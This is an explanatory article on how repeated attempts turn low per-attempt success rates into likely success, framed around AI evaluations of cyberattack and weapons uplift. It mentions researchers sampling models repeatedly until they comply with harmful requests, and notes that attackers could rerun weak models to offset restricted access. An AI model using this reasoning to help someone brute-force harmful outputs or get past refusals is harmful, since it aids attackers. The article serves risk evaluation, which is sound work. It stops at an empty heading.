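# Repeated attempts as a way around unreliable skills in hazardous tasks

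## What does it mean to get around an unreliable step by repeating it?

A person or an AI system that usually fails at a task may still complete it by trying many times. This is important for judging the risks of AI. AI developers and government institutes test whether AI models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon, and they often report the result as a success rate, such as completing an exercise in 2% of runs. Even a rate that low may offer little protection if nothing stops a user from running the model a few hundred times.

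### Chains of steps

Hazardous tasks tend to be long. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, describes an offensive operation as a chain of "atomic tasks", each a single problem in one main area of cybersecurity. A chain can take an expert weeks or months. Each step needs its own ability, or subskill, and someone can have most of them but lack one.

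Even a mundane flaw, such as a misconfiguration, can take a chain of steps to exploit. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes one that let an ordinary user of a computer system reach other users' work and data. Exploiting it took five independent steps in a row, and one AI model found the path for less than £150 in computing charges.

A task is conjunctive if it succeeds only when every step succeeds, and disjunctive if it succeeds when any one of several routes or attempts does. As *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains, a conjunctive outcome is never more likely than its least likely condition, while a disjunctive outcome is at least as likely as its most likely condition. Risk modellers use the same distinction for attacks. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the probabilities that each successive phase of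 a cyberattack will succeed, assuming the earlier phases have succeeded.

Multiplication is unkind to long chains even when every step is fairly reliable. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten coding agents (AI models that write and run software on their own) sequences of 20 programming requests, each building on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time. Twenty steps at 95% multiply out to about 36%, and the agents got through 39% of the sequences without missing a request or breaking earlier work. (They ended with working software in 51%, because they sometimes repaired earlier damage along the way.)

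If a subskill works only one time in twenty, the whole task works at most one time in twenty, however good the person is at everything else. An evaluator who finds a single missing subskill may therefore conclude that the person can't do the task.

### One weak step, tried 60 times

Suppose a gardener wants to grow a new plant from a shrub that is hard to propagate. The job has five steps: choose a parent plant, prepare the compost, get a cutting to root, pot the rooted cutting, and plant it out. Every step always works except rooting, which succeeds only 5% of the time, so a gardener who takes one cutting gets a new shrub one time in twenty.

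The same gardener can take 60 cuttings. If each has an independent 5% chance of rooting, at least one will root about 95% of the time. The per-attempt success rate, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is still 5%. But the third step is now a disjunctive problem within a conjunctive task, because it succeeds if any of the 60 attempts succeeds.

The other four steps must still all succeed, which limits how much retries can help. If each of them works 95% of the time instead of always, the job succeeds about 4% of the time with one cutting and about 78% with 60. With 60 cuttings, most of the remaining failures come from the four steps that seemed reliable.

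The gardener can also repeat the third step alone, because the parent shrub and the compost are still there after a cutting dies. When a failure sends everything back to the beginning, each retry means repeating the whole chain. Government evaluators counted each full run as one attempt when they tested Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the model completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and the evaluators had already given the model initial access.

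Treating each step as either a pass or a fail is a simplification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that some early phases of an attack, such as gathering information about the target, arguably cannot fail at all, but how well they go affects the odds of success in every later phase. Similarly, a gardener who accepts the first cutting with a few thin roots may lose it at planting time.

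### Four conditions

The gardener's 95% depends on four conditions:

1. The success rate is above zero.
2. The failures do not all share one cause.
3. The gardener can recognise a success.
4. Failures are affordable and leave the way open for another try.

The sections that follow test these conditions against evidence from software, simulated cyberattacks, laboratories and one weapons programme. None of them is a formality.

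If the species cannot root from cuttings at all, 6,000 attempts will fail just as 60 would. After only a few tries, though, a success rate of zero looks the same as a very low one. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore recommends that an evaluator who reports that a model never solved a task also report how much money was spent trying, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. By the same reasoning, a rise from 0% to 1% deserves more attention than its size suggests, because at $1 a run, a 1% success rate means one success for about $100 on average.

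Shared causes are harder to see. A fungus in the compost can kill all 60 cuttings at once, in which case they amount to a single attempt. For AI models, the shared cause is often that some tasks are too hard. A model that always solves a third of its tasks and never solves the rest has an average success rate of 33%, but retries would gain it nothing. Real results fall between that case and fully independent attempts. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, cites a coding agent that solved 33.2% of its tasks on a first attempt. Five fresh attempts solved 49.5%, but would have solved 86.7% if every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success. The 20-request sequences in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment show the same clustering. All ten models completed 16% of the sequences on the first attempt, and none of the ten completed another 16%. Independent failures would have produced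 fewer than one sequence of either sort.

Success can be hard to recognise. A cutting can stay green for weeks without growing a root, and a gardener who pots it anyway wastes the later steps and may throw away a good cutting to make room. Coding agents similarly declare a request finished once their own tests pass. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether a piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Unnoticed mistakes also affect later requests, which fail about twice as often when they start from broken code.

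The last condition concerns both what an attempt uses up and what happens when it fails. Taking a cutting requires little effort, but a small shrub has only so many shoots. In computer security, Irregular points out, a failed attack can leave the target unchanged and the route open, and an attacker who does not care which of many systems falls can move on to the next. But if the attacker wants one particular, well-guarded system, a failed attempt may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system, or close the route for good.

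### Counting attempts

Studies of how much AI models gain from repeated attempts often use three terms. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model solves in a single attempt, averaged over attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a task, and researchers call its average over a set of tasks "coverage". Best-of-n means making n attempts and keeping the one that a check or score ranks highest.

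Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, while best-of-n also requires the third condition, that someone or something can pick out a correct attempt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured both on 164 short programming problems. Their model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt each. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When they kept only the attempt to which the model assigned the highest average probability, the figure was 44.5%. Most of the gain from repetition therefore depended on a test that could tell working code from broken code.

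Bad scoring can make extra attempts harmful, not just wasteful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that more attempts make it easier to find answers that exploit errors in the scoring. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that a check that sometimes accepts wrong answers limits success no matter how many attempts are made.

The usual estimate of pass@k also assumes that each attempt is an independent draw from the same model on the same problem (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026), which is far from true of many real retries.

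### Trying again, learning, and going another way

A fresh retry uses nothing learned from earlier failures. The 60 cuttings are fresh retries, so the gardener could plant them all on the same afternoon. In a retry that learns from the last failure, the gardener changes something, such as using less water or a warmer windowsill, and the success rate may change. Switching to another route means giving up on cuttings and sowing seed instead.

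People who fail repeatedly seem to do some mixture of the first two. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*, traced runs of failure among applicants for US medical research grants, founders of start-up companies and armed groups attempting lethal attacks. The last failure before a success was better than the first, which should not happen if success came from chance alone, though the evidence was weaker for start-ups. Long runs of failure were also more common than pure chance would predict, whereas steady learning should make them rare. A large group in each field never succeeded, despite failing about as many times in a row as those who eventually did.

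Evaluators can control what information an AI model has about its earlier attempts when it tries again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit multiple answers within a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the extra submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25.2 percentage points when evaluators told the model whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they did not. The feedback made no significant difference on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of the five test sets, more than nine in ten runs without feedback ended because the model kept submitting nearly the same answer. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes such repetition as a common failure when each new answer builds on the previous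 ones.

Fresh runs avoid that problem but discard whatever the model had worked out. McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones using the same total computation. The ten runs raised the share of problems solved from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on the mathematics problems. Newer models generally gained less from restarting.

It is unsettled whether a model should see its own failed attempt when it retries. Yang argues that it should not, because the visible errors make the next attempt worse. As evidence, Yang cites a coding agent that solved 76.1% of its tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts, where independent attempts would have reached 98.6%. This evidence is weak, because Yang's model has a free parameter set to match this figure, and hard tasks could produce the shortfall even if seeing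 earlier errors did no harm. Yang's other examples show an even larger shortfall, although their retries started fresh, without the failed attempts in view.

Cuadron and Gupta found that retrying helped when it came with information about the failure. One message that verification had failed, followed by one round of repair, raised the share of completed sequences from 51% to 59%. Opening a new conversation on the same broken code, without the message, did not help. *ReAPO* (2026), a study of training models to retry, reports a similar result for a small model on competition mathematics. Second attempts made with knowledge of the first failure solved more problems than independent attempts did, once the total number of attempts was large enough.

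Switching routes is the only one of these responses that can get around a success rate of exactly zero. A shrub that never roots from cuttings may grow well from seed. Switching also helps when attempts fail for a shared reason, as long as the new route does not have the same weakness. Anterola and colleagues include this in their model of cyberattacks, where an attacker can get into a network either by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. Two independent routes that each work 5% of the time give a combined chance of nearly 10%, as would two tries at the same route if their failures were independent.

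Changing the approach can still leave the odds of success very low. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 12 computer tasks that an AI agent had already failed partway through, and had three models retry the work, verify its current state, or hand it to a replacement agent. The best model, using whichever response had looked best in earlier trials, succeeded in only about 8% of new trials. The low rate is partly an artefact of the set-up, because in more than half of all trials the model failed to follow the required procedure and so never reached the final check.

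## How many attempts does a low success rate require?

If attempts are independent and the success rate never changes, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is about three divided by the success rate, which is about 60 attempts at 5% and 300 at 1%. Real attempts usually break one or both assumptions. Far fewer or far more attempts may then be needed, or no number may be enough.

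### From one attempt to many

The easiest way to find the chance of at least one success is to work out the chance that every attempt fails. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If no attempt affects any other, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)^n

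With p at 5% and n at 60, the chance that all the attempts fail is 0.95^60, or 4.6%, which gives the gardener's 95% chance of rooting at least one cutting. Solving for n gives the number of attempts needed for any target:

n = ln(1 − target) / ln(1 − p)

| Success rate per attempt | Mean attempts to first success | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
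|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 20% | 5 | 4 | 14 | 21 |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 20 | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The mean in the second column, M, is 1/p. The actor always makes one attempt, which fails with probability 1 − p. A failure leaves the actor where they started, needing M more attempts on average. So M = 1 + (1 − p)M, which gives M = 1/p.

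The mean is a poor guide to what any one actor will experience. At a 1% success rate, half of all actors succeed within 69 attempts, while 37% still haven't succeeded after 100. Past failures also don't reduce the expected number of attempts remaining, so someone who has failed 200 times at 1% still needs another 100 attempts on average.

The table also assumes that no failure cuts the attempts short, for instance by exposing the actor.

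### When a failure sends everything back to the start

Suppose a task has five steps, each of which succeeds 20% of the time. The chance of completing all five in a row is 0.2^5, or 0.032%, so an actor who must start again after every failure needs 3,125 runs on average. Because 80% of runs end at the first step, the average run lasts only about 1.25 steps, which brings the average total to 3,905 step attempts.

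Saltzer (1996) calculates such totals one step at a time in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, notes for a computer engineering course at MIT. A step with a 20% success rate takes five tries on average. Each try at the last step of a chain requires the actor to complete all the earlier steps first, so the total for k steps is five plus five times the total for k − 1 steps. For one to five steps, the totals are 5, 30, 155, 780 and 3,905. For m steps with success rate p, the general formula is (p^−m − 1)/(1 − p).

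If the actor can keep each finished step, the five steps simply add up. Each takes five tries, so the whole task takes 25.

Making more attempts does very little to close that gap. An actor who can keep finished steps has a 58% chance of completing the task within 25 step attempts, while one who must restart has only about a 6% chance within 250. Greater skill helps more, but even doubling the success rate of every step to 40% leaves the restarting actor needing 161 step attempts on average. A single save point after the third step helps almost as much. At the original success rate, it lowers the average to 185 step attempts, with 155 for the first three steps and 30 for the last two.

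If each attempt at a step took ten minutes, a person who could check and keep each finished step would probably complete this task in an afternoon. But an evaluator who measured only full runs would report a success rate of 0.032%, and might reasonably call it negligible.

Long chains have the same problem even when each step is reliable. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagines two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins the groups in tens, so he has to redo only a few parts after an interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch if there were a 1% chance of an interruption at each part.

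The estimate was too high because Simon counted the work lost per interruption instead of the work lost per completed assembly. Saltzer's notes give corrected figures of 2,316,257 steps for Tempus and 1,174 for Hora, a ratio of 1,973. Hora would need 1,110 steps even if the phone never rang, so securing his work every ten parts prevents nearly all the work lost to interruptions.

The gap between restarting and keeping progress narrows when an unbroken run is fairly likely. Kimi K3 completed its 32-step simulated attack in one of ten runs. If all the steps had been equally hard, each would have had a success rate of about 93%. Completing the attack would then take an average of about 130 step attempts if each failure meant starting over, and about 34 if progress were kept.

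### Checks that let errors through

To keep a finished step, the actor has to know that it is finished. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, analyse a procedure that checks each result, keeps the first one that passes, and gives up on the whole task if nothing passes within a set number of tries. A step can go wrong because no result passes within that limit or because a wrong result passes. More tries make the first problem rarer but don't reduce the second, because the share of wrong results among those that pass depends only on how the results are produced and how good the check is.

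Suppose the check rejects a share r of results, and a share a of those it accepts are wrong. With up to R tries at each of N steps, the chance that every step ends with a correct result is at least

[(1 − r^R)(1 − a)]^N

In an example from Liu and colleagues, a task has 100 steps, the check rejects half of all results, and the actor may try each step 12 times. If one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong, the chance of a fully correct chain is at least 95.6%, and the whole task takes fewer than 200 tries on average. If one accepted result in 100 is wrong, the guarantee falls below 37%, and unlimited tries would not raise it above that. (The true chance may be higher, since a later step sometimes repairs an earlier mistake.)

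The check can be less accurate when the chain is short. In the five-step task, a check that lets through one wrong result for every 19 correct ones still leaves a 77% chance that all five steps are right.

Frequent checks can let an AI model complete a very long series of steps. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues had a model solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, in a version that takes more than a million moves. The model typically made about one error in 1,000 moves, which would ruin an unchecked run early. The researchers gave the model the strategy and the current position, asked for one move at a time, and sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. The model finished without an error. By their analysis, the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves between votes.

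Voting works only when the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, so it suits steps that usually succeed and can't correct a step that usually fails in the same way. Even in this puzzle the errors were not fully independent, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. For a step that succeeds 20% of the time, the actor will usually need some outside test of success.

### Why an average misleads

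The formula applies to one task with one success rate, but evaluators usually report an average over many tasks. The three sets of tasks below all have an average success rate of 5%.

| How the 5% average arises | Tasks solved after 1 attempt each | After 59 attempts each | After 299 attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Rates spread evenly from 0% to 10% | 5% | 83% | 97% |
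| 50% on a tenth of tasks, 0% on the rest | 5% | 10% | 10% |

In the last set, five attempts solve nearly all the solvable tasks, and the other 54 add almost nothing. For any given average success rate, retries solve the most tasks when every task has the same rate, so putting an average into the formula gives the maximum share of tasks that retries can solve.

The middle row looks close to the first, but the hardest tasks increasingly slow progress as attempts accumulate. Solving 99% of tasks takes 90 attempts each if every success rate is 5%, and 999 if the rates are spread evenly from 0% to 10%. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues found this pattern when AI models repeatedly attempted mathematics problems, and when researchers repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the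 chance of having no success fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average usually fell much more slowly, following a power law, because items with tiny success rates made up a growing share of those still without a success.

The exception supports their explanation. One model complied with every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so none of the requests were very resistant, and its average did not follow a power law.

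Coding tasks can come closer to the all-or-nothing case. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 147,002 runs by AI coding agents, which attempted many tasks more than once. They measured how often runs at the same task had the same outcome, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always. The four combinations of model and software scored between 0.71 and 0.82. When a model fails such a task, another attempt will probably fail too.

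A set of tasks with a lower success rate on the first attempt can have a higher one after repeated attempts. In arithmetic tests by Liu and colleagues, one model solved 8% of problems on the first attempt and 98% within 32 attempts, while another model, on a harder kind of problem, went from 14% to only 84%.

These differences matter less to an actor who needs only one success, on any task. In all three rows of the table, a single attempt at each of 59 tasks, picked at random from a large collection, gives about a 95% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs to complete one particular task can't spread their attempts across tasks in this way, and will fail if that task is impossible for them.

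### What a run of failures reveals

An evaluator who has seen only failures can use the earlier table to judge how high the success rate could still be. At a 5% success rate, 59 attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time, so 59 straight failures are good evidence that the rate is below 5%, but poor evidence that it is below 1%.

Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. After n failures and no successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from zero to about 3/n. Researchers use the rule to judge how common a drug's side effects might be when none appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The approximation is good for more than about 30 attempts. For ten failures, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is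 26%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a drug never causes the effect, and that readers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. Both warnings apply to tests of dangerous abilities. An evaluator who gives a model poor tools or too little time may record a long run of failures at a task where the model would succeed sooner for another user.

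The rule also shows how much testing it takes to rule out success by a persistent actor. Suppose an evaluator wants to be 95% confident that someone making 100 attempts has at most a 5% chance of succeeding even once. The success rate per attempt would have to be below about 0.05%, and showing that would take roughly 5,800 failures in a row.

Unlike a confidence interval, Bayesian updating accounts for what the evaluator believed beforehand. Suppose the evaluator thinks it equally likely that the success rate is 5% and that the task is impossible. An attempt at an impossible task always fails, while an attempt at a task with a 5% success rate fails 95% of the time, so each failure multiplies the odds that the task is possible by 0.95. After 20 failures, the probability that the task is possible has fallen from 50% to 26%. After 59, it is under 5%, and another 59 attempts would have only about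 a 4% chance of producing at least one success.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If the only options had been that the task was impossible or that it had a 1% success rate, the same 59 failures would leave a 36% probability that it was possible. An evaluator who began by treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely would be even more optimistic. After n failures, they should give the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, which is 1.6% after 59 failures, and the next 59 attempts about a 50% chance of at least one success.

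So two evaluators can see the same 59 failures, and one can put the chance of a success in the next 59 attempts at 4% while the other puts it at 50%. They disagree only about how plausible very low success rates were before the attempts. Many of the tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues studied had success rates close to zero that only showed up over thousands of attempts, which is a reason to take low rates seriously.

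### Learning between attempts

When an actor learns from failures, the chance of success changes from one attempt to the next. If the chances of success over n attempts are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

Even slow learning greatly reduces the number of attempts needed when the starting success rate is low. An actor stuck at 1% needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the rate instead rises by one percentage point after each failure, the actor needs only 23. The rate on the 23rd attempt is still only 23%, so an evaluator who tested the actor at that level of skill would see it fail most of the time.

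Learning can also stop, which makes an evaluator's job harder. Yin and colleagues modelled people who draw on a limited number of their past attempts when they try again. Those who draw on fewer than a critical number improve a little over the first few attempts and then level off, while those who draw on more keep improving. Drawing on slightly more than the critical number works as well as drawing on every past failure. Two people close to that number can therefore look alike at the start and end up with very different results. In the records of scientists, start-up founders and armed groups, failures already differed by the second attempt between those who eventually succeeded and those who did not. This difference is between group averages, so it does not show which individual will succeed.

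### When to abandon an attempt

Attempts also take time, and an actor can sometimes save time by abandoning one before it has clearly failed. Suppose a computer search finishes in one minute 10% of the time and otherwise takes 1,000 minutes. If every run is left to finish, the search takes about 900 minutes on average. Restarting it after each unsuccessful minute reduces the average to 10 minutes. But if every run takes exactly an hour, an actor who always restarts after 59 minutes will never finish.

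The best cutoff depends on how running times vary, which the actor may not know. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) found a schedule that works reasonably well without that knowledge. Its runs have lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, in any suitable unit of time, and a run twice as long follows every two runs of the same length. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (2026), which applies the schedule to a search by a language model, uses eight runs of 5 rounds, four of 10, two of 20 and one of 40. Each length gets 40 rounds in total, so the search never uses too many rounds on one wrong guess about the best cutoff.

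Not knowing the best cutoff increases the average time only modestly. If the best fixed cutoff would take L steps on average, the schedule takes at most a constant multiple of L × log L. No other schedule designed without knowing the running times can improve on that guarantee by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee concerns the average time to success for someone who can keep trying until they succeed. As *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) notes, it does not mean that cutting runs short will improve the odds of success within a fixed budget. Each restart also discards the work done so far, the same loss that made the five-step task take so much work.

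Srinivasan and colleagues tested restarts under a fixed budget by replaying recorded runs of coding agents. Each task had a budget of 75,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). After 20,000 tokens, a simple monitor picked the less promising half of the runs, and a fresh run replaced each of them, using the remaining 55,000 tokens. Letting the original runs continue solved about 5 to 8 percentage points more tasks than restarting them. Across all the budgets and stopping rules they tried, continuing solved more tasks at lower cost in 216 of 224 cases. The monitors could somewhat distinguish hard tasks from easy ones, but they did no better than chance at predicting early which runs at the same task would succeed. A restart helps only if the abandoned run was less likely to succeed than its replacement.

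Restarts seem to work better when the new run can use some of the earlier work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped runs that a monitor expected to fail and gave each replacement run the code changes from the abandoned one. The share of tasks solved rose from 66.6% to 71.8%, but only to 66.8% when the replacement started from nothing. The same alarms triggered both kinds of restart, so the extra five points came from the saved changes. Nobody had checked those changes, and the new run could inspect, use or discard them.

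## What do AI models gain from many attempts, and how is a success recognised?

AI models can solve far more problems in thousands of attempts than in one, as long as each attempt has some chance of being right. Someone still has to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones. If a computer can check each attempt quickly and reliably, nearly all of the gain remains. Otherwise most of it can be lost, and even a check that sounds accurate may accept more wrong answers than right ones.

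### One attempt against 10,000

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave AI models up to 10,000 separate attempts at each problem. Four of their five problem sets covered school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming contests and formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. The fifth, SWE-bench Lite, consists of real faults reported in open-source software, and to save money they limited it to 250 attempts per problem. Every attempt at a problem used the same prompt, so attempts differed only because a model picks its words partly at random.

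Coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, rose on all five sets. Some of the largest gains went to very weak models:

| Problems | Model | Coverage with one attempt | Coverage with many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in real software | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Competition mathematics | Pythia-160M | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 attempts) |
| Programming contests | Gemma-2B | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 attempts) |
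| Programming contests | All eight Pythia models | 0% | 0% (10,000 attempts) |

The software result drew the most attention because the best system at the time solved only 43% of the faults in one attempt. Retrying with a weaker model could also be cheaper than using a better one. Five attempts per fault with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. So if a would-be attacker can run a weaker model many times, keeping the strongest models from them may achieve less than those models' single-attempt scores suggest.

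The last row of the table shows that some success rates really are zero, or nearly so. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models were trained on too little code.

All these models are now old, but newer ones also gain from retries. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of agents that build software by operating a computer, one agent solved 11 of 29 game tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. It solved ten of those 18 every time, so retries could matter for the other eight.

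### Where the power law comes from

Brown and colleagues noticed that, once coverage is high, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts often falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b), where b is a constant for a given model and set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues traced this power law to problems with tiny success rates, and their argument also shows how many such problems there must be for the law to hold.

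If a problem has success rate p, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which is close to e^(−kp) when p is small. After k attempts, a model has therefore almost certainly solved the problems with success rates far above 1/k and almost certainly not solved those with rates far below it. The share of problems left unsolved is roughly the share with a success rate under 1/k.

Now suppose that the share of problems with a success rate below some small number x is proportional to x^b. Putting 1/k in place of x gives an unsolved share proportional to k^(−b), which is the power law. The exact version adds up the failures over all problems. If the density of problems near zero is C × p^(b−1), then for large k

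unsolved share ≈ ∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is a fixed number once b is known. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, the average can follow a power law only if success rates are spread in this way near zero.

The exponent b determines how quickly the benefit of retries shrinks. If success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, b is 1, and doubling the attempts halves the unsolved share. If b is 0.3, because many more problems have success rates near zero, each halving of the unsolved share multiplies the attempts needed by about ten. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, contrast this with a single problem, where each halving of the chance of failure takes the same number of extra attempts.

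The law fails if the spread has a different shape near zero, and an evaluator can't easily tell whether it does, because very low success rates look the same as zero. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that adding more problems doesn't remove this uncertainty when the number of attempts per problem is fixed, because many different spreads of difficulty would produce the same counts. Any forecast of coverage at larger numbers of attempts therefore has to assume a shape. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the spread of success rates directly, which cut the error in the estimated exponent about tenfold compared with fitting the coverage curve, on artificial data with a known answer. Their method still extends an assumed curve into a region where the evaluator has seen only failures.

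### Lucky guesses

Part of the gain in coverage may have little to do with ability. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) built a program that guesses answers without using the question. It tries the most common answers from the competition mathematics set's training problems, in order of frequency. Many answers in the set are small whole numbers, and the program's first 1,000 guesses included the right answer to 73% of the test problems.

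Every Pythia model did worse than that with the same number of attempts. Pythia-160M's rise from 0.27% to 57% is therefore not evidence of hidden mathematical ability. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one of the nine, the model set up a nonsensical equation about two cyclists but still got the correct number of miles.

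Stronger models beat the guesser, but most of their advantage comes from the first few attempts. Llama-3-70B covered 97% of the problems in 1,000 attempts, while ten of its attempts followed by 990 guesses from the list covered 91%. Yona and colleagues suspect that a model either has the knowledge to solve a problem or can do little better than guess.

Their objection is much stronger for short answers than for long ones. No list of common answers will contain a working program or a formal proof, so guessing explains little of the gain on those tasks. Even on short answers, the objection doesn't apply equally to all models. Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to school arithmetic problems by a small Llama model and found sound reasoning in over 90% of them. The comparison also slightly favours the guesser, because a model often repeats answers and the guesser never does.

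The guesser scores 73% only because the evaluators had the answer key and could identify which of 1,000 guesses was right. An actor with a real goal may not care whether a success was lucky, but without the key they couldn't tell from the guesses alone which one was right.

### Attempts that fail together

Guessing aside, coverage (the share of problems solved at least once) usually rises more slowly than a model's average success rate would suggest. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, gets the competition mathematics problems right 27% of the time on average. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, it solves 61% of them at least once in ten attempts. If the problems were equally hard and the attempts independent, it would solve 96%.

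Repeated attempts at a problem may fail because one failure makes the next more likely, or because the problem is hard. Bay and Yearick separated these explanations using records of a small model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate barely changed from session to session. The correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.40, and differences in difficulty accounted for nearly all of it. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n therefore works well for calculating the chance of at least one success in n fresh attempts at a problem with success rate p.

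This correlation also limits how much an evaluator learns from repeated attempts. If attempts at the same problem have correlation ρ, n of them give as precise an estimate of the model's average score as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) attempts at different problems. That number never exceeds 1/ρ. In the records of Brown and colleagues, ρ was between 0.4 and 0.6, so 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as precise an estimate as two attempts at different problems.

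Fresh attempts can be statistically independent and still produce the same answers. The 256 attempts in a session were typically only about as varied as 13 equally common answers. Repetition increases when a model picks its words less randomly. *UpSkill* (2026) proposes training a model to use distinct strategies instead of relying on chance to vary its attempts.

Adding randomness also produces more errors. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Sampling More, Getting Less* that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. They studied 14 language models and found that variety is hard to get because the models put most of their probability on a few valid continuations and rank many of the other valid ones below invalid ones. Increasing the randomness therefore adds invalid continuations along with new valid ones. The problem is worse in longer outputs,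 because each additional word is another chance to go wrong.

An actor could instead switch to a different model, but models tend to fail on the same problems. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* considers splitting attempts at competition mathematics between Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a model from another company. If their failures were independent, the mix would solve 5 percentage points more problems, but the actual gain was 1.6 points. Among 500 real software faults, 26 were not fixed by any of the 175 AI systems that developers had submitted to a public ranking.

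Some pairs of models share fewer failures than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and counted how often two models gave the same wrong answer. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. Pairs whose writing shared the most patterns, as measured with a file-compression program, averaged 0.167, while pairs that shared the fewest averaged 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of their answers made almost no difference. Choosing the second model carefully might therefore remove about half of the excess agreement. However, this is a correlation across existing models, and even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance.

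When every model fails, dividing the task can work better than repeating it. *MOOSE-Star* (2026) trains models to reconstruct scientific discoveries by finding the right inspiration in earlier research and then building a hypothesis on it. Gains from brute-force attempts levelled off with many discoveries still out of reach, because each attempt needed two unlikely things to happen together. Retrieving the inspiration first made many cases easier. An actor gets the same advantage from keeping finished steps.

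### Producing an answer and picking it out

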